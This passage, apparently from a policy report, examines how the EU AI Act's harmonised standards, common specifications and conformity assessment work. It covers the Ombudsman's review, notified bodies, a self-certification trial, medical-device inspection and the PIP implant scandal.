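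The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the complaint. In her opening letter, Anjinho (2025) announced that her office would also inspect Commission documents. After the Commission replied in February 2026, she identified a gap in the case law. She wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) dealt with access to finished and approved standards, but not to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Court has therefore neither confirmed nor rejected the Commission's narrow reading of the judgment.

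In her decision of 25 November 2026, she found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that standards underwent a "meaningful substantive review" before approval. She also suggested ways for the Commission to push the standards bodies towards more transparency, and this request was the headline of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) two days later. Her favourable finding on review rests on a short record, since the Commission had by then cited only one standard for the Act.

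In the risk management draft, the committee has so far left each provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable, which complicates the argument on both sides. Critics fear that a private committee will make value choices that belong to elected legislators, but under this draft companies would make them. Defenders point out that standards are voluntary and that the Commission reviews them before they gain legal effect, but that review covers the text of the standard and not the threshold that a company later sets under it. Better access to JTC 21's minutes would show how the committee reached this position, but not what level of risk the maker of a CV-ranking tool had accepted.

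### Common specifications and the code of practice

Common specifications let the Commission bypass the standards committee. One ground for adopting them under Article 41 is that the standards bodies have missed the deadline, provided that no suitable standard has been cited or is expected within a reasonable time. Following common specifications brings a presumption of conformity, as following standards does. They are less optional than standards, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its solution is at least equivalent.

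The Commission has an obvious case for adopting common specifications, since two deadlines have been missed, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. It preferred to support JTC 21, whose standards would reflect the state of the art and a consensus among those involved, and it mentioned guidance as a way to fill gaps in the meantime. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would at least make a public institution answerable for any threshold, which is what the critics want. It is less clear that the Commission could write them faster, since reviewing the existing drafts alone occupied a dozen officials.

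The wider standardisation system may change before the Commission has to decide. The Commission has proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012 with a new regulation on European standardisation, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a think tank on open technology that welcomed the proposal.

Unlike with high-risk systems, the EU did not wait for standards before applying the duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act allows harmonised standards for these models too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It refers providers to a code of practice, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard. A company can use its adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, but does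 not gain the presumption of conformity that a cited standard would give, as stated in the Parliament's timeline.

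## What trials, interviews and past cases show about conformity assessment

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of nearly all the high-risk AI systems in Annex III, including recruitment tools, assess their own systems and can sell them without an outside check. Outside assessors mainly deal with biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, whose own laws already require outside assessment. The evidence on how well either arrangement suits AI is thin, consisting largely of a trial on an art installation, a desk study of factory inspection, some interviews and a scandal over breast implants.

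### Three routes to the CE marking

| System | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Internal control under Annex VI | The provider |
| Biometric system (Annex III, point 1) | Annex VI if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications, otherwise Annex VII | The provider or a notified body |
| Medical device with high-risk AI (Annex I, Section A) | The procedure in medical device law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body |

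Internal control consists of three checks. The provider of the CV-ranking tool first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, for which it can rely on the cited standard EN 18286. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets Articles 8 to 15. The provider sets the pass mark itself, and also decides whether a tool that misses one suitable candidate in five is good enough. Finally, it checks that how it built the tool, and how it plans to monitor the tool after sale, match the documentation. For example, if the documentation describes a test on Portuguese CVs, the provider must confirm that the test took place.

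The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. The provider must keep the file for ten years, but no authority has to read it before the sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment.

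If another company sells cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist and needs a notified body, Annex VII requires that body to assess the company's quality management system and technical documentation. The body can obtain the training and test data where it needs them, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can demand access to the trained model only when other ways of verifying conformity have failed. After certification, it carries out periodic audits. The provider can normally choose its notified body, but when the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

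A maker of software that looks for tumours on scans follows medical device law, which requires a notified body for all but the lowest-risk devices. That assessment also covers Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. In 2026 the European Union added a requirement that the assessor examine the AI Act's quality management system as well as the one for medical devices. If a system falls under both a product law and Annex III, the product law's procedure applies.

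### How a missing standard brings in an assessor

For the CV-ranking tool, a missing standard affects only the evidence, because the provider carries out the assessment alone either way. For the watchlist cameras, it also changes the procedure, because the provider must go to a notified body if no harmonised standards or common specifications cover the requirements, or if it applies them only in part. EN 18286 is too narrow to remove that obligation.

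JTC 21's timetable will therefore help to determine who checks facial recognition. Providers of biometric systems can assess their own systems if the remaining standards are cited before the Annex III rules begin to apply in December 2027, but otherwise they will need an outside assessor. If the Commission cited the risk management draft as it stands, it would remove one of the obstacles to self-assessment even though no public body had set an acceptable level of risk.

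Some product laws contain a similar rule. Toy manufacturers, for instance, can generally avoid third-party assessment if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Under the amended Article 43(3), the maker of a toy with high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The same paragraph then states that high-risk status "does not affect the choice" of procedure, which is hard to reconcile with that condition. The most likely reading is that the option still exists in law but toy makers cannot use it until the AI standards exist, which gives them a reason to want the standards by August 2028.

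### Finding enough notified bodies

A notified body needs staff who understand both AI and the Act. It also needs its member state to have set up a designation procedure. Member states have been slow to do this, and Germany's implementing law cleared the upper house of its parliament only in July 2026. In *KI-MIG* (2026), TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing organisations, welcomed the law and called for efficient designation procedures to be developed quickly. Its members would earn fees from the assessments, but they would also have to carry them out. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and the activities each may perform, so any shortage should be visible.

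The amendments let bodies already notified under a product law in Section A of Annex I assess AI against Articles 8 to 15 straight away, if their existing notification included a check on their independence and competence under parts of Article 31. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

According to the preamble, the interim powers last for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so they would expire about six months before the high-risk rules for products begin to apply in August 2028. Article 43 itself gives only the deadline for bodies to apply for designation, not an end date for the powers. Manufacturers that want certificates early can benefit in the meantime. But a body that applies in January 2028 may still be waiting for its designation when demand peaks, and it is debatable whether it could still use the interim powers during that wait.

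Bodies that want designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application and undergo one assessment, if the product law allows this. A new Annex XIV divides AI into codes that define what each body may assess. Remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition have separate codes, and other codes cover the underlying technology, such as systems that process text, images or sound. Agentic AI falls under a code for emerging technologies. The codes should stop a body with experience only of image analysis from certifying a chatbot, but they also split a small number of experts into even smaller groups.

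The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays.

The new Article 42(3) also avoids repeating the cybersecurity part of the assessment. A system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the amendment mainly makes it easier to find. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, so a CV-ranking tool could be well protected against hackers and still rank people badly.

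### A trial of self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a system that recognises emotions from faces. It is part of an art installation in which a webcam records a visitor watching a film, and the plot changes with the visitor's expression. The team had tried to certify the original software in earlier work but could not repair it, so they rebuilt the model, assessed it, improved it and reassessed it.

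They used a long, questionnaire-like catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue covers fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection. The team assessed only fairness and reliability, and left out other areas of medium risk for lack of time.

The rebuilt model chose the right emotion out of four in about 54% of cases, which seems mediocre but much better than chance. Technical tests then showed that its average confidence was only about 27%. A model that rated all four emotions equally likely would give each 25%, so this one was barely distinguishing between them. The documents from the earlier attempt had reported accuracy but not revealed this problem.

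The team enlarged the model, added images and labelled them by gender, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above a minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 78.7%. The team concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for the two areas. But if both figures describe the same test images, the improved model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by about ten points. A high confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, so this one may give false reassurance.

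The results for different groups are more troubling. Accuracy was above 68% for people under 70 but only 45.61% for those over 70. The team did not correct this, because they could not find more data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They said that other uses would require a solution before certification. They also accepted a gap of 7.85 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served racial groups. These decisions may be reasonable for an art installation. But a company selling a CV-ranking tool could give the same reasons for ignoring poor results for applicants over 60, and under internal control nobody outside the company would have to approve that decision before the sale.

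Autischer and colleagues state that their exercise does not establish legal compliance, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and they had no cited standard to use. Emotion recognition is also in the biometric part of Annex III, so without standards to cover the requirements, the provider would have to use a notified body rather than assess the system itself. The trial shows what a careful team can discover about its own system, and what it can excuse, but it is little evidence of how companies under commercial pressure would behave, since it involved a single academic team with no product to sell.

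### Inspecting implants with AI

*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) compares the AI Act with existing European and US rules for medical devices. It focuses on factories that make the riskiest class of devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves. Workers inspect these products by eye, and manufacturers would like to use deep learning to detect defects that are hard to define in ordinary software. The difficulties the paper describes are predictions, because the study tested no system and involved no notified body.

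One prediction concerns the amount of test data. Manufacturers often calculate the number of items they need with the success-run theorem:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the required confidence and R is the required reliability, meaning the share of defects that the method should catch. Typical values for high-risk inspections are 95% for C and 99% for R. The formula then gives 299 defective items after rounding up, and the system must catch every one. Passing this test gives 95% confidence because a system that caught exactly 99% of defects would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 299.

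The Act sets no such number, and Zanon Diaz and colleagues think the Act is compatible with this method. But good factories produce few defects, so a manufacturer may not have 299 faulty heart valves to photograph, let alone enough to train the model as well, and artificial defects may not resemble real ones. Deep learning could need even larger samples because nobody can inspect its rules as they can those of conventional software.

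The paper also predicts new work after installation, because the AI Act requires monitoring even of a model that never changes, while current rules generally do not require a manufacturer to recheck a pass-or-fail inspection unless something goes wrong. Manufacturers already keep validation records for as long as a patient may live, sometimes more than 70 years, and keeping all the high-resolution training images for that long would be far more expensive. The paper proposes storing every image of a defect and a random sample of the rest. It also proposes running a new model for two or three months with its results hidden while people continue to inspect the products, then comparing its results with theirs.

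Some of the paper's assumptions are now out of date. It treated the inspection system as high-risk because it is a safety component, and acknowledged that this was an inference. The narrower 2026 definition excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control, so a camera that checks packaging for scratches is probably exempt. A camera that checks heart valves for cracks is more likely to be high-risk, although it is part of the factory and not of the valve. The paper also expected ISO/IEC 42001 to become a harmonised standard, but the Commission has since found it unsuitable for Article 17.

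In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the testing association TÜV-Verband warned that a reform of medical device law would take medical devices out of the AI Act. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the European Parliament's health committee had adopted its position on the reform. On the day of the vote, 3 December 2026, TÜV-Verband warned again that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. The committee's vote does not change the law, so manufacturers must for now prepare for requirements that may not apply to them in this form.

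### What companies expected

Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel interviewed 23 organisations for *European AI Standards*, published in March 2025. Companies expected to need about a year to put a technical standard into practice. At the time, they thought they would have less than that between the completion of the standards and August 2026, when the high-risk requirements were originally due to apply. They also expected considerable costs, which are a greater burden for small firms with few legal and technical staff.

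These are forecasts by people with an interest in lighter rules, and they predate both EN 18286 and the postponement to December 2027. Still, the estimate of a year suggests that a provider needs the standards by about the end of 2026 to be ready on time, and most of the standards will miss that date. The risk is greater for a biometric company, which may have to prepare for assessment by a notified body while hoping that a late citation of the standards makes it unnecessary.

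### What a notified body can miss

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had assessed its quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice in *Schmitt* (C-219/15), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. By the time French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, surgeons had implanted PIP products in hundreds of thousands of women.

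Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017 the Court held that the law then in force did not generally oblige a notified body to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, but that a body with evidence of a possible breach had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The Court also said that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim damages from one.

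The EU responded by tightening medical device law. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits, during which the notified body may run further tests, but it does not require surprise visits. The maker of the tumour-detection software would still get surprise visits under medical device law, while the maker of the watchlist cameras would get them only if its notified body chose to make them.

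An AI provider could plausibly commit a fraud like PIP's by submitting one model for assessment and selling another, or by describing carefully selected training data that it never used. Software is easier to check in one respect, because an inspector can compare the digital fingerprints of the assessed model and the one on sale in seconds. But providers update software far more often than PIP changed its silicone, and an assessor may find it hard to tell which updates matter. The PIP case shows how an outside assessor can fail when a company deceives it, but not how often that happens or whether PIP would have behaved any better without an assessor.

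### Should providers assess themselves?

The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment partly by pointing to professional certifiers' limited experience outside product safety. A testing organisation with expertise in lifts, for example, may know very little about recruitment. The provider knows its model and data best, and self-assessment spares it the fees and the wait for an assessor. If the provider abuses this trust, a market surveillance authority can demand the system's documentation and order the system off the market. The emotion recognition trial gives the argument for self-assessment some support, since the team found a serious fault by testing its own model.

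A provider that assesses its own system profits from a favourable result, and the safeguard against this is supervision after sale. Such supervision works better for products whose faults are easy to notice. A kettle's owner can see that it is faulty, but a rejected job applicant knows only that she did not get an interview. The provider and its customers hold most of the data that would reveal a pattern in these rejections. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the technical documentation through the market surveillance authority, but they need a reason to request it.

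An outside assessor (a notified body) would help most with checking facts, such as whether the provider ran the tests it describes and whether its data match its description. It would help less with judging whether the level of protection is sufficient, because it could ask for better reasons but would have no numerical threshold to enforce. Mandatory assessment could also leave small providers waiting for one of the few qualified bodies.

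Requiring random checks of some self-assessed files would be a cheaper compromise, because every provider would know that its file might be checked. The Act does not provide for such checks before sale, though market surveillance authorities could do something similar afterwards. The Act does let the Commission extend third-party assessment to the other uses in Annex III, including recruitment. The Commission must first consider how well internal control is preventing harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work.
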